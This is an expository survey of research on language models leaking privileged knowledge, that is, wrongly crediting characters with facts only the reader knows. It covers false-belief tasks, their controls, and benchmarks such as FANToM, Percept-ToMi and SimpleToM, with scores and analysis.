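# Leakage of privileged knowledge when language models reason about less-informed agents

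## What counts as a leak of privileged knowledge, and how a test can show one

A fact is privileged when it is available to a large language model, either from its training or in the text it receives, but not to the person the model is reasoning about. The model leaks the fact when it attributes knowledge of it to that person, or has the person speak or act on it. The person may be a character in a story, a participant in a conversation or the model's user. Avoiding this error takes theory of mind, the ability to work out what others perceive, know, believe and want, and to predict their behaviour from it. People make a related error, called the curse of knowledge, when what they know biases their judgement of someone less informed.

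Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave language models short stories like this one. John puts a cat in a basket, closes it and leaves for school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work. John comes home and wants to play with the cat. The model must complete the sentence "John will look for the cat in the". The correct word is "basket", because John left the cat there and nobody has told him that it moved. The word "box" is a leak, because it gives the cat's actual location, which John has no way of knowing.

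Anyone who reads the story knows where the cat is, and a model that receives the whole text has the same information. The model computes each next word from its entire input, which still includes the sentence about the box when the question is about John. To answer correctly, it has to work out that John was at school and so did not see Mark, and that his belief still rests on what he saw before he left. A character's access is what that character could see, hear, read or understand in the situation.

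*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) describes games and simulations that keep a record of who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character knows. The software passes this record to a model that speaks as one character at a time, so the model receives information that its character doesn't have.

### The classic false-belief tasks

The cat story is a false-belief task, a test in which a character misses a change and the respondent must say what the character now believes or will do. Wimmer and Perner published the best-known version for children in 1983. As Wellman, Cross and Watson retell it in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (2001), a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. His mother then moves it to a drawer, and the child being tested must say where Maxi will look. The textbook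 *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) reports that in the original sample, none of the three- and four-year-olds pointed to the place where Maxi had left the chocolate, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds.

A child who lost track of the story and guessed between cupboard and drawer would be right about half the time. Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies and found that children score below that level at the start of the preschool years and above it by the end. Three-year-olds typically name the drawer, where the chocolate really is, which is the error that a leak of their own knowledge would produce.

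The other classic task uses a container with a misleading label. In Kosinski's version, a bag holds popcorn but its label reads "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag, reads the label and does not look inside. The model then completes a sentence in which Sam calls a friend and says what the bag she has found is full of. Sam should say "chocolate", so a model that answers "popcorn" has leaked privileged knowledge.

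Kosinski also fed this story one sentence at a time to OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 and sampled its completions after each step. When the model had read only that the bag was full of popcorn, 98.8% of its completions had Sam report popcorn, which was sensible because nothing yet gave Sam a reason to be wrong. The completions moved towards chocolate when the story introduced the false label, and GPT-4 settled on chocolate once it was clear that Sam did not look inside. Assuming that a character knows the facts is therefore a reasonable default. A leak happens when the model keeps that assumption after the text has given it reason to drop it.

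A wrong answer can also have more ordinary causes. Bloom and German (2000) point out that a child who understands that beliefs can be false still has to follow two characters, notice that one of them could not have seen the switch, and remember both where the chocolate was and where it is now. Experimenters therefore ask control questions about where the chocolate really is and where Maxi put it. Wellman and colleagues note that many studies keep only the children who answer these correctly. Kosinski similarly tested models with a second prompt, "The cat jumps out of the", which a model can complete correctly only if it has kept track of the cat.

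### The true-belief control and the two opposite errors

A respondent can pass every false-belief task without thinking about anyone's beliefs by assuming that the character is always wrong. A true-belief control detects this by using a matched version of the story in which the character learns the truth. If John stays in the room and watches Mark move the cat, or Mark phones to tell him about it, John should look in the box. If Sam opens the bag before she reads the label, she should say that it contains popcorn. A respondent who assumes that characters are always wrong will fail these controls.

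With the control in place, the test can catch two errors that run in opposite directions. Besides the leak there is the ignorance error, in which the model treats someone who has the information as if they lacked it. For the cat story the possibilities are these:

| | Model treats John as informed ("box") | Model treats John as uninformed ("basket") |
|---|---|---|
| John knows about the move (true-belief control) | Correct | Ignorance error |
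| John does not know about the move (false-belief task) | Leak | Correct |

A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between the two errors. Suppose three models each answer 100 false-belief items and 100 true-belief items. Model A always names where the object really is. Model B always names where the character first put it. Model C picks one of the two places at random.

| Model | Correct on false-belief items | Correct on true-belief items | Correct overall | Errors |
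|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, always the real location | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% | 100 leaks |
| B, always the original location | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% | 100 ignorance errors |
| C, coin toss | about 50 of 100 | about 50 of 100 | about 50% | about 50 of each |

All three score about 50% overall. Someone who ran only the false-belief half would conclude that B is perfect at theory of mind and A is incapable of it, yet neither tracks what the character believes. B never leaks only because it never names the real location for anyone. A report of how often a model leaks therefore needs to give a separate score for each half.

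The controls also need to be cases in which the object really moves, or the label really misleads, and the character finds out. In one of Kosinski's controls, Mark takes the cat out of the basket, plays with it and puts it back. The cat's original and current locations are then the same, so A and B both answer correctly and the item doesn't distinguish them. A bag with an accurate label has the same problem. If a third of the 100 true-belief items were like this, model B would get about 33 of them right, and its score would slightly overstate its ability.

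A failed control can also be interpreted in more than one way. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models (2025)* uses the true-belief task as a baseline to separate models that cannot follow the story from models that lack theory of mind. But Model B could answer every factual question about the cat and still fail the baseline on every item, because it fails out of a fixed habit rather than poor comprehension. The factual questions are therefore a better test of comprehension.

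Each of Kosinski's 40 tasks contained a false-belief story, three true-belief controls, and a version of all four with the two places or the two contents swapped. Each of these eight stories had one prompt about the facts and one about the belief, and a model solved the task only if it answered all 16 prompts correctly. Models A and B would both solve no tasks. This strict scoring avoids crediting either model with theory of mind, but the share of tasks solved does not show which kind of mistake a failing model made.

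These controls came out of the early dispute over theory of mind in language models. Kosinski posted the first version of his paper, without them, in February 2023 and concluded that theory of mind may have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning language. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, replied that small changes to the stories reversed the results, and that such failures should outweigh a high average. He argued that if a machine gets 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right but cannot do 213 × 261, nobody should say that it has learned to multiply. Kosinski objected that Ullman had reworked only two of his 40 tasks, and that a handful of failures does not give a failure rate. He also revised his own test. GPT-3-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from November 2022, had solved 90% of the original tasks, but it solved 60% after he corrected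 the stories and 20% once the true-belief controls counted. Ignorance errors are a likely cause of the last 40-point drop, because the model had passed the false-belief stories in those tasks. GPT-4 went from 95% to 75%, which Kosinski compares to the level of six-year-old children. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, think that much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "having" theory of mind, which are giving the same answers as people and reaching them by the same computation. In 2026 van Duijn and colleagues judge that leading models match people on a range of these tests, but that harder tests have not supported the claim of spontaneous emergence.

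### What evidence of a leak requires

Experimenters can count leaks from a model's answers without settling what "having" theory of mind means. But one wrong answer is weak evidence of a leak, because a model that says "box" may have lost track of the cat or picked one of two containers at random. To show a leak, an experimenter needs to establish that the model knows the fact, that the character has no access to it, that the answer is not a guess, and that the model can use the fact when the character does have access. Zhang's experiments on role-play check all four. In one scene, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in the warehouse, within earshot of a game character who does not know the language. When a companion asks what they said, the character mentions a mirror in the warehouse.

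A model that could not read Spanish could not leak what a Spanish sentence says, so Zhang asked each model to translate the foreign sentence in a separate call. He tested 11 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and all of them translated both the object and the place correctly in at least 85% of cases in every language. In a false-belief task, the question about where the cat really is likewise checks whether the model has the information it could leak.

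The text has to establish that the character lacks access to the information. If a story mentions only that a character was "nearby" when two others spoke, readers may disagree about what she heard, and a model that treats her as knowing what was said has not clearly made a mistake. Zhang's scenes avoid this problem by listing the languages the character knows or by marking speech as inaudible to her.

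He also asked the models, out of character, whether the character could hear and understand the speech. The answer helps locate the cause of a leak, but doesn't determine whether there is one. One model, GLM-4.7-Flash, answered in all 288 foreign-language scenes that the character understood. Its characters leak because the model misjudges their access. The other ten models judged access correctly in 87% to 100% of those scenes, so their leaks must mostly arise after that judgment.

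Guessing is harder to exclude in free speech than in a choice between two containers, since a character might hit on the warehouse merely because warehouses are where people hide things in games. Zhang gave each scene a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. A reply scores a target if it names the object or place from its own scene, and a foil if it names one from the twin. The measure for each reply is

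D = I(target) − I(foil),

where each I is 1 if the reply contains such a mention and 0 if it does not. Zhang averages D over the scenes and models and calls the result net use.

Suppose a model's replies don't depend on the Spanish, but 20% of them mention a warehouse. In the scene where the mirror is in the warehouse, those replies add 20 percentage points. In the twin, where the hidden place is different, they count as foils and subtract 20, so net use is zero. A model that repeats the hidden fact in 70% of replies, and never names the twin's, gets 70 points. Kosinski's swapped stories control for the same problem more simply, since a model that tends to answer "box" gains on one version and loses on the other.

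By this measure, the 11 open-weight models used speech their characters could not understand 66.7 percentage points more often than the guessing baseline. When Zhang counted only scenes where the model had correctly judged the character's access, the figure was 68.4 points.

Testing whether the model can use the fact when the character has access matters most for models that seem not to leak, because a character who never repeats anything she hears will also leak nothing, much like model B. Zhang's controls make the same speech accessible, for example by giving the character fluent Spanish or a working translator, to measure how often she passes the content on. Three proprietary models, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, had a net use of at most 1 percentage point for speech the character could not follow. They used the content in about 99% of replies when she could follow it, which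 shows that their silence in the first case depended on her access.

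## From what a character perceived to what it believes

When a model wrongly predicts that John will look in the box, it may have failed to track his absence or inferred the wrong belief from it. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tests perception inference (working out what a character perceived) separately from perception-to-belief inference (working out what the character believes as a result).

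In one story, Ella and Lucas are in a cellar, where a pair of boots is in a cupboard. Lucas leaves, and Ella moves the boots to a pantry. Perception inference means listing who witnessed each event: both knew the boots were in the cupboard, but only Ella witnessed the move. Perception-to-belief inference means using that list to conclude that Lucas will look in the cupboard. A model that answers "pantry" may have treated Lucas as still present, or it may have tracked his departure but given the boots' real location anyway.

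### Conversations that a character partly misses

Jung and colleagues take part of their material from an earlier benchmark, *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023). It has about 10,000 questions on 256 conversations in which characters leave and later return. In one conversation, Kailey goes to get a coffee while Linda, David and Sally keep talking about Linda's new dog, a golden retriever. Nobody mentions the breed again after Kailey returns.

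InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, wrote the conversations from prompts that told it who should leave and with what excuse. GPT-4 then summarised what the absent character had missed and turned it into factual questions, such as "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" For each factual question there are six types of question about the characters:

| Question | Form of the answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
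| What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | Free text | She does not know |
| The same question | Choice of two | She does not know |
| Who knows the correct answer to the breed question? | List | Linda, David, Sally |
| Does this character know the correct answer? | Yes or no, for each character | No for Kailey, yes for the others |
| Who knows that the dog is a golden retriever? | List | Linda, David, Sally |
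| Does this character know that? | Yes or no, for each character | No for Kailey, yes for the others |

In the two-option version, the model chooses between "Kailey believes Linda has a golden retriever", which Kim and colleagues call the omniscient-view belief, and "Kailey does not know the breed", the belief centred on the character. The wrong option gives Kailey knowledge of something she missed, so every wrong choice is a leak. A model that always chose the less informed option, like model B in the previous section, would get a perfect score here, but it would get some of the questions about who knows the breed wrong.

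The scores below are percentages for the shorter version of each conversation, which contains only the part around the absence. The last column gives the share of facts for which a respondent got every type of question right, leaving out the free-text one.

| | Belief, two options | Who can answer (list) | Who knows this (list) | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93.8 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 87.5 |
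| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 73.3 | 37.8 | 36.4 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4 with chain of thought | 80.6 | 51.1 | 63.6 | 26.6 |
| ChatGPT | 53.5 | 40.0 | 43.9 | 0.1 |
| InstructGPT (davinci-003) | 17.7 | 56.3 | 33.8 | 0.4 |

Guessing would score 50% on the two-option question, so ChatGPT's 53.5% could be little more than guesswork. InstructGPT's 17.7% is too low to be guesswork; it chose the omniscient view more than four times out of five. Kim and colleagues deliberately gave the wrong option more words in common with the conversation, so InstructGPT may have picked the more familiar-looking sentence without concluding that Kailey knew the breed.

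InstructGPT also had the best score of these models, without chain of thought, at listing who could answer the factual question. It was better than GPT-4 at identifying who had the information, but far worse at keeping that information out of the absent character's beliefs. Most of the other models scored lower on the lists than on the two-option question, even though a sound answer about Kailey's belief depends on knowing who heard about the dog. Kim and colleagues call success in one format but not the others "illusory" theory of mind.

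Requiring consistency across formats lowers any imperfect score. A model that got each of five questions right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors, would get all five right only 33% of the time. GPT-4's drop from 73.3% to 12.3% is due partly to this effect and partly to its poor answers when asked for lists. The students' score dropped much less, which suggests that their few mistakes were about the same facts. They answered only 32 sets of questions, so their 93.8% represents 30 sets.

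On the list questions, the models made more leaks (including someone who had missed the information) than ignorance errors (leaving out someone who had heard it). When Kim and colleagues added the instruction "let's think step by step", leaks became rarer, but for most models ignorance errors became more common. Part of the effect of chain of thought was to make the models more likely to say that someone did not know. Longer input made the task harder. GPT-4's score on the two-option question fell from 73.3% to 65.9% when it was given the full conversation.

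Scores for current models are scarce. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) describes a plan to run several benchmarks on new reasoning models, which was abandoned because of the expense and environmental impact. In *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 76% on FANToM, where guessing would score 50%. The chance level and text length suggest that this is the two-option question with the full conversation. If so, GPT-5.4 is about ten points above the GPT-4 of 2023 and still well below the students. GPT-5.4 also scored 90% on ToMi, an older benchmark of very short stories in which characters move objects between containers.

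### Perception questions and belief questions compared

FANToM's questions about who knows a fact nearly isolate the perception step, but they don't test who was present for each remark. Jung and colleagues added perception information to ToMi and FANToM. For Percept-ToMi, they took 600 story-question pairs from ToMi, half with true beliefs and half with false ones, and labelled every sentence with the characters who perceived it. For Percept-FANToM, they marked when each character joined and left a conversation, which determines who heard each utterance.

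They then gave eight models three tasks. In the perception task the model lists the perceivers of every sentence, and its score is the share of sentences for which the list is correct. The belief task is the original question, such as where Lucas will look for the boots. In the third task the model gets the same question together with the correct list of perceivers, so it only has to draw the conclusion. These are the results for the false-belief stories in Percept-ToMi, in per cent:

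| Model | Perception | Belief | Belief, given the perceivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 90.4 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 95.0 | 78.0 | 72.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.7 | 59.7 | 60.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 88.6 | 27.7 | 38.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 79.8 | 29.0 | 72.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 73.3 | 12.7 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.8 | 80.3 | 32.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.5 | 23.7 | 43.2 |

Jung and colleagues conclude that models are generally good at inferring what characters perceive and poor at the step from perception to belief. Claude 3 Sonnet fits this conclusion best. It identified the perceivers of 89% of sentences but answered only 28% of the belief questions correctly, and giving it the correct list of perceivers raised that score by only 11 percentage points.

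A high perception score doesn't show that a model got the crucial sentence right, because the score weights every sentence equally. The story about the boots has 12 sentences, most of which have nothing to do with the answer. A model that wrongly listed Lucas as a witness to the move could still score 92% by getting the other 11 right. The third task is better evidence because it gives the model a list with any such mistake corrected. Four of the eight models still did worse on false beliefs with the list than without it.

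With the list, Llama 3's score on false beliefs fell from 80% to 32%, while its score on true beliefs rose from 45% to 81%. It seems to have moved from treating characters as uninformed to treating them as informed. Its average accuracy over the two halves changed much less. Claude 3 Haiku moved in the opposite direction, gaining 43 points on false beliefs and losing 25 on true ones. For these two models, the list seems to have changed how readily they treated characters as informed more than it helped them work out what each character believed.

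In the false-belief conversations of Percept-FANToM, GPT-4o identified the listeners for 97.7% of utterances but scored only 1.7% on the belief task. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the perception score is an average over single utterances, many of which everyone heard, while the belief score requires correct answers to five types of question about the same fact. If a model got 98% of utterances right and its errors were unrelated, it would label every utterance correctly in only about two-thirds of 20-utterance conversations. That is still far above 1.7%, so there is probably a real gap between perception and belief, but its size is unknown.

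### Why knowing who perceived an event may not prevent a leak

Jung and colleagues attribute the gap to a weakness in inhibitory control, the psychological term for the ability to suppress irrelevant information while pursuing a goal. On this account, the model has the information that Lucas was out of the room, but the sentence about the pantry is in its input and still influences the answer.

To test this, they used the correct list of perceivers to delete everything the character had missed, then asked the belief question again. On ToMi's false-belief questions, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 38% with the list alone to 99%, and Llama 3's rose from 32% to 98%. All five models in this comparison reached at least 97%. A later section covers methods that filter stories this way.

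The result shows that the hidden sentences cause the errors, but it provides less evidence about how models infer belief from perception. Once the text contains only what Lucas saw, the last known location of the boots is the cupboard, and a model can answer correctly without considering Lucas. On true beliefs, four of the five models also did worse with the filtered story than with the list, which the inhibition account doesn't predict. GPT-4o fell from 85% to 66%.

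Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, kept the hidden events in the Percept-ToMi stories but put a phrase such as "Liam does not know that" before every event the character had missed. Accuracy on false beliefs rose substantially, and accuracy on true beliefs did not fall. A model can therefore have the privileged fact in its context without leaking it, provided the text explicitly states that the character does not know it. The list of perceivers indicates this only by leaving out the character's name. The added phrase also supplies the inference from "did not see" to "does not know", which may be the step that models fail to make. Jeon and Lee use "inhibition" to describe behaviour and make no claim about what happens inside the model.

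Models that process images as well as text show a similar pattern. *CARD* (2026) tests four of them in scenarios that include an agent that holds a lever for a gate and can see only a few cells around itself. The models' answers about what the agent knew depended on whether it could perceive the event, while their answers about what it believed followed what had really happened. The models had some grasp of what the agent could perceive but did not use it when they reported the agent's beliefs.

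Models handle some forms of this inference well. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) tests them on a text that states which of two painters a character can see. The model must give the colour that the character has reason to believe is correct. Three 7-billion-parameter models solved this whichever painter acted first, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors. The models had only two events to keep apart and did not have to work out what the character could see.

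### Newer models and longer histories

Jung and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar separation with current models. In its household task, several people move through a house, handle objects and message each other, and the model reads the complete record. In response to separate requests, the model reports where things are, what evidence about locations each person has received, and where each person now believes things to be. A further request supplies the evidence, and the model reports the beliefs again. Scores are percentages of individual entries.

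| Model | State of the world | Evidence each person has | Belief | Belief, given the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.0 | 86.5 | 94.7 | 99.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0 | 75.8 | 71.2 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.3 | 42.3 | 62.8 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.1 | 33.8 | 49.3 | 60.2 |

Most of the belief errors made by Claude Opus 5.5 and Qwen3.5-27B disappear when the prompt includes what each person has seen or heard. So these two models mainly struggle to work out who has which evidence, a step that Jung and colleagues found was easy for the models they tested. Qwen3.5-4B improves less, so it also has trouble working out what a person would believe given that evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview already makes almost no errors at either step.

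The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they give the model different hints. Jung and colleagues list who perceived each sentence and leave the model to work out what that implies. Yin and colleagues give the model the statements each person has obtained about locations, which is closer to the answer. Their evidence question is also harder in one respect, since it asks for statements that the person has since found to be out of date. This may be why GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher on belief than on evidence.

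Claude Opus 5.5 made most of its mistakes where leaks would be expected, in cases where a person had received no new evidence and should have kept the old belief. It was wrong in 35.7% of these cases, compared with 7.6% of cases where the person had learned something new. GPT-6.1 Sol showed the opposite pattern, with error rates of 4.4% and 15.9%. An error in the first kind of case isn't necessarily a leak, because the model could also wrongly answer that the person has no idea where the object is.

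The weakness does not appear in every task. Yin and colleagues also gave the models a scheduling problem in which five people announce their calendars and some later learn privately that an appointment cannot move. Claude Opus 5.5 got every belief right on this problem.

### Has the model lost track of the events?

Bloom and German objected that children may fail because they lose track of the story. Their objection applies at least as much to a model that has to recall one event out of a hundred.

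In FANToM, Kim and colleagues scored the models' answers to the factual questions by counting the words they shared with reference answers. InstructGPT scored 60.9 and GPT-4 scored 62.9, yet they were 56 points apart on the two-option belief question. In the household task of Yin and colleagues, even the smallest model got 93% of the entries about the world right, but only 49% of those about beliefs. Qwen3.5-27B described the whole scene correctly at 192 of the 218 moments they examined, but its account of who had which evidence was incomplete at all 192.

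The scheduling task shows that the objection is sometimes right. Qwen3.5-4B reconstructed the actual calendars in only 24% of cases and the beliefs in 3%. A model that usually fails to reconstruct the calendars is unlikely to reconstruct someone's false beliefs about them, so its low belief score is not evidence of a leak.

Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, built the comparison into their test by asking two questions with the same answer. Their program, StorySim, generates stories in which characters walk between rooms and see each other only when they are in the same one. Suppose Bob, Charlie and Alice meet, and Alice then goes to another room. Later Charlie meets her elsewhere without Bob, and then she moves again, alone. The belief question is "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" The control question is where Alice went when Bob and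 Charlie were in the same room as her. The answer to both is the room she went to after the three of them met.

With stories of 100 events, every model did much worse on the belief question, and the newer GPT-5.4 was only 9 points better at it than GPT-4. Getachew and Saparov also counted the cases where a model got only one of the two questions right. For every model, that was more often the control question, and the Qwen3.5 models never answered a belief question correctly after failing its control. This would be expected if tracking events is necessary but not sufficient for answering questions about beliefs. Twelve students averaged 96% on belief questions generated by the same program.

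However, the control question specifies the relevant moment, when Bob and Charlie were both with Alice, whereas the model has to find that moment itself to answer the belief question. A model could read the story correctly and still fail the belief question because it did not work out which meeting Bob's belief depends on. The gap between the two questions therefore includes the perception step as well as the belief step.

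The wrong answers also suggest that few of these failures are leaks. A leaked answer would name the room where Alice really ends up. In a related set of StorySim questions, GPT-4's most common failure was replying that there was not enough information. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 most often ran out of space while still reconstructing the story. When the models named a wrong room, it was most often the place where the characters first crossed paths. StorySim gives good evidence that questions about beliefs are harder than questions about events, but its error rates are a poor measure of how often models attribute their own knowledge to a character.

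### Noticing knowledge that a character could not have

All of these tests ask directly what someone knows or believes, which signals that the character's perspective matters. Yang and colleagues leave out that cue. Their title refers to a view in anthropology that humans differ from chimpanzees in understanding what others know and intend, but their study compares models only with people.

In one of their tasks, the model reads a story of about 600 words and says whether it is logically consistent. Half of the 1,000 stories contain a planted error in which a character says or does something that depends on information the character could not have, such as an event that took place far away. Separate scores for the two halves show in which direction each respondent errs:

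| | Sound stories accepted | Faulty stories detected | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82% | 70% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88% | 48% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 27% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 86% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 10% | 51% |

GPT-4o accepts almost everything and Gemini 3 Pro objects to almost everything, so neither the 92% nor the 86% shows much ability to tell the stories apart. Claude Opus 4.5 comes closest to the human result. The human figures are not very high either, and they come from two people who answered 50 questions each.

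When a model accepts a faulty story, it lets a character use information that only the reader has. This resembles a leak, but the model might just have overlooked the relevant sentence in a long text. To check this, Yang and colleagues asked models to point out the faulty passage and scored how well the marked words matched it, from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 scored 0.12. Its score rose to 0.30 when the researchers highlighted both the faulty event and the place where the story introduces the information, and to 0.61 when they also told it to consider what the character knows. People scored 0.86 with the highlighting alone.

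They take the effect of this instruction as a sign that models do not understand how actions depend on knowledge. The results also fit a milder interpretation, in which models can check what a character has access to fairly well but often don't unless the question calls for it. This seems more likely for GPT-5.4, since the instruction doubled its score without adding any facts about the story. However, GPT-5.4 still scored below humans, which suggests that the check is also unreliable.

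Their other task asks what a character will do next and, like the benchmark SimpleToM, never mentions knowledge. For example, Mark throws a stick for his dog Rufus. Rufus stops beside an injured person, out of Mark's sight, and Mark calls the dog. The model must choose whether Mark will look for Rufus or phone for an ambulance. Choosing the ambulance is a leak, because the reader knows that someone is hurt but Mark does not. People chose correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 69% for Claude Opus 4.5, 61% for GPT-5.4, 49% for GPT-4o and 50% for guessing. Explicitly telling the models to consider what the character knows raised accuracy by 14.8 percentage points on average, and the best model then reached 85%.

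## From a correct belief report to a wrong prediction or action

Yang and colleagues asked only what Mark would do. If a model predicts that he will phone for an ambulance, it may have inferred that he knows about the injured person, or it may not have taken his knowledge into account at all. In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) asked about both awareness and behaviour in the same story. Most models correctly answered that the character was unaware of a fact, but many of them still predicted that the character would act on it.

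### Three questions about the same story

Every SimpleToM story has two sentences. The first states something unusual that the main character has no way to notice, and the second describes what that character does. In one story, a bag of crisps contains mouldy ones, and Mary takes it from the supermarket shelf to the cashier. The model gets three questions in separate prompts, each with two options:

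| Question | Options | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness: is Mary likely to know about the mould? | Yes, no | No |
| Behaviour: what will Mary probably do next? | Pay, report the mould | Pay |
| Judgement: Mary paid and did not report the mould. How would you describe this? | Reasonable, not reasonable | Reasonable |

Each answer follows from the one before. Mary cannot see into the bag, so she does not know about the mould. She will therefore pay for the crisps, which is reasonable given what she knows. A model that predicts she will report the mould has leaked privileged information. A model that calls her payment unreasonable has probably done the same, although it might be judging the outcome, which is bad whatever Mary knew.

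The stories avoid words such as "see", "notice" and "believe", so the model has to infer, for example, that a crisp bag is opaque. Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories set in shops, hospitals, schools and offices. Three crowdworkers checked that each fact was unusual and hard to notice, and that the correct action was likely only if the person was unaware of the fact and the wrong action only if the person was aware of it. Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 stories that no worker objected to.

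The version of the paper published in 2026 covers 21 models. These are some of the results, in per cent, where guessing would score 50:

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2 | 23.6 | 16.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3 | 64.4 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
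| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

The difference between the first two scores is a lower bound on how often a model gave incompatible answers. GPT-5 was right about awareness in 98.5% of stories and about behaviour in 64.4%. So in at least 34% of stories, it answered that the character was unaware but predicted an action that makes sense only for someone who knew. For GPT-4o the minimum is 46%. GPT-3.5, by contrast, answered in most stories that the character knew, so its wrong predictions are mostly consistent with its wrong answers about awareness.

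Behaviour prediction did not steadily improve with newer models. GPT-5 predicted behaviour no better than Claude 3 Opus, released more than a year earlier, though GPT-5 was much better at judgement. OpenAI's o1 did far worse than its preview version, and setting it to reason for longer raised its behaviour score by only 1.4 points. Newer models' scores on the similar task about Mark and his dog suggest that the problem persisted after GPT-5.

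GPT-4o probably wasn't guessing when it scored 49.5% on behaviour. Accuracy varied widely between types of situation, and a model that is usually right in some situations and usually wrong in others can average 50% without guessing. In stories about healthcare products, accuracy was close to the awareness score. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models more careful about such topics. Most of the judgement scores are too low to be the result of guessing. When people answered the questions for 50 of the stories, their accuracy fell much less from awareness to behaviour and judgement than the models' did.

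SimpleToM has no true-belief controls, such as a version in which Mary opens the bag and finds the mould. Gu and colleagues left them out because a model can pass them by reporting the facts, without tracking anyone's beliefs. Without them, however, a model that treated everyone as uninformed would get a perfect score. This matters more when a change of prompt raises a score than it does for the low scores in the table, where the models erred by treating uninformed people as informed.

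### What reminders and step-by-step prompts change

Gu and colleagues tried several additions to the prompt. One was a reminder, which put the awareness question and the model's own answer to it above the new question. Another told the model to think step by step, and a more specific version also told it to think about what each person is aware or not aware of. Each cell gives the behaviour score and then the judgement score:

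| Addition to the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 / 15.3 | 58.2 / 10.0 | 67.0 / 24.9 |
| Think step by step | 62.8 / 39.2 | 57.2 / 35.2 | 77.2 / 39.4 |
| Reminder | 82.8 / 42.2 | 89.5 / 25.8 | 96.9 / 84.1 |
| Think step by step, including about awareness | 87.4 / 86.7 | 87.5 / 79.9 | 92.7 / 77.8 |
| Reminder and the awareness version together | 93.5 / 94.7 | 94.9 / 90.7 | 96.9 / 96.5 |

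Prompting models to think step by step helped less than mentioning awareness, and one of GPT-4o's answers shows why. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox to the community garden. When prompted to think step by step, GPT-4o wrote that the toolbox held a dangerous snake, so the neighbour would be concerned mainly about safety, keep his distance and call animal control. The answer did not address how the neighbour could know about the snake. With the prompt about awareness, GPT-4o noted that he did not know and predicted that he would offer to help carry the toolbox.

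Gu and colleagues conclude that models can infer what someone knows but cannot reliably apply it. GPT-4o's answer about the snake fits the milder explanation that seemed likely for GPT-5.4, in which the model doesn't work out what a character knows until a question prompts it to. GPT-4o answered the awareness question correctly in a separate prompt, so that answer doesn't show that it made the inference when predicting behaviour.

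The reminder helps to tell these explanations apart because it puts the conclusion in the prompt. With the reminder, GPT-4o still got 17.2% of behaviour questions wrong. It had answered 95.6% of the awareness questions correctly, so wrong reminders can account for at most 4.4 points of that. In at least 12.8% of stories, then, GPT-4o had just read that the character was unaware and still predicted the informed action. The equivalent minimum is about 8% for Llama 3.1 405B and 1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models sometimes fail to apply what they have already concluded, as most models did in the role-play experiments, but much less often than the original scores suggest.

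The judgement question is harder to interpret, because a model can take the character's ignorance into account and still disapprove. In one story, William has an infected spider bite on his stomach, and a coworker who doesn't know this invites him to a beach volleyball tournament. In the question, the coworker expects William to accept enthusiastically and doesn't suggest that he see a doctor. Even with the prompt about awareness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet called this unreasonable. It noted that the coworker might not know about the bite, but argued that nobody should assume enthusiasm without considering that a person may have reasons to decline. That is a strange standard for a casual invitation, but the answer doesn't treat the coworker as knowing about the bite.

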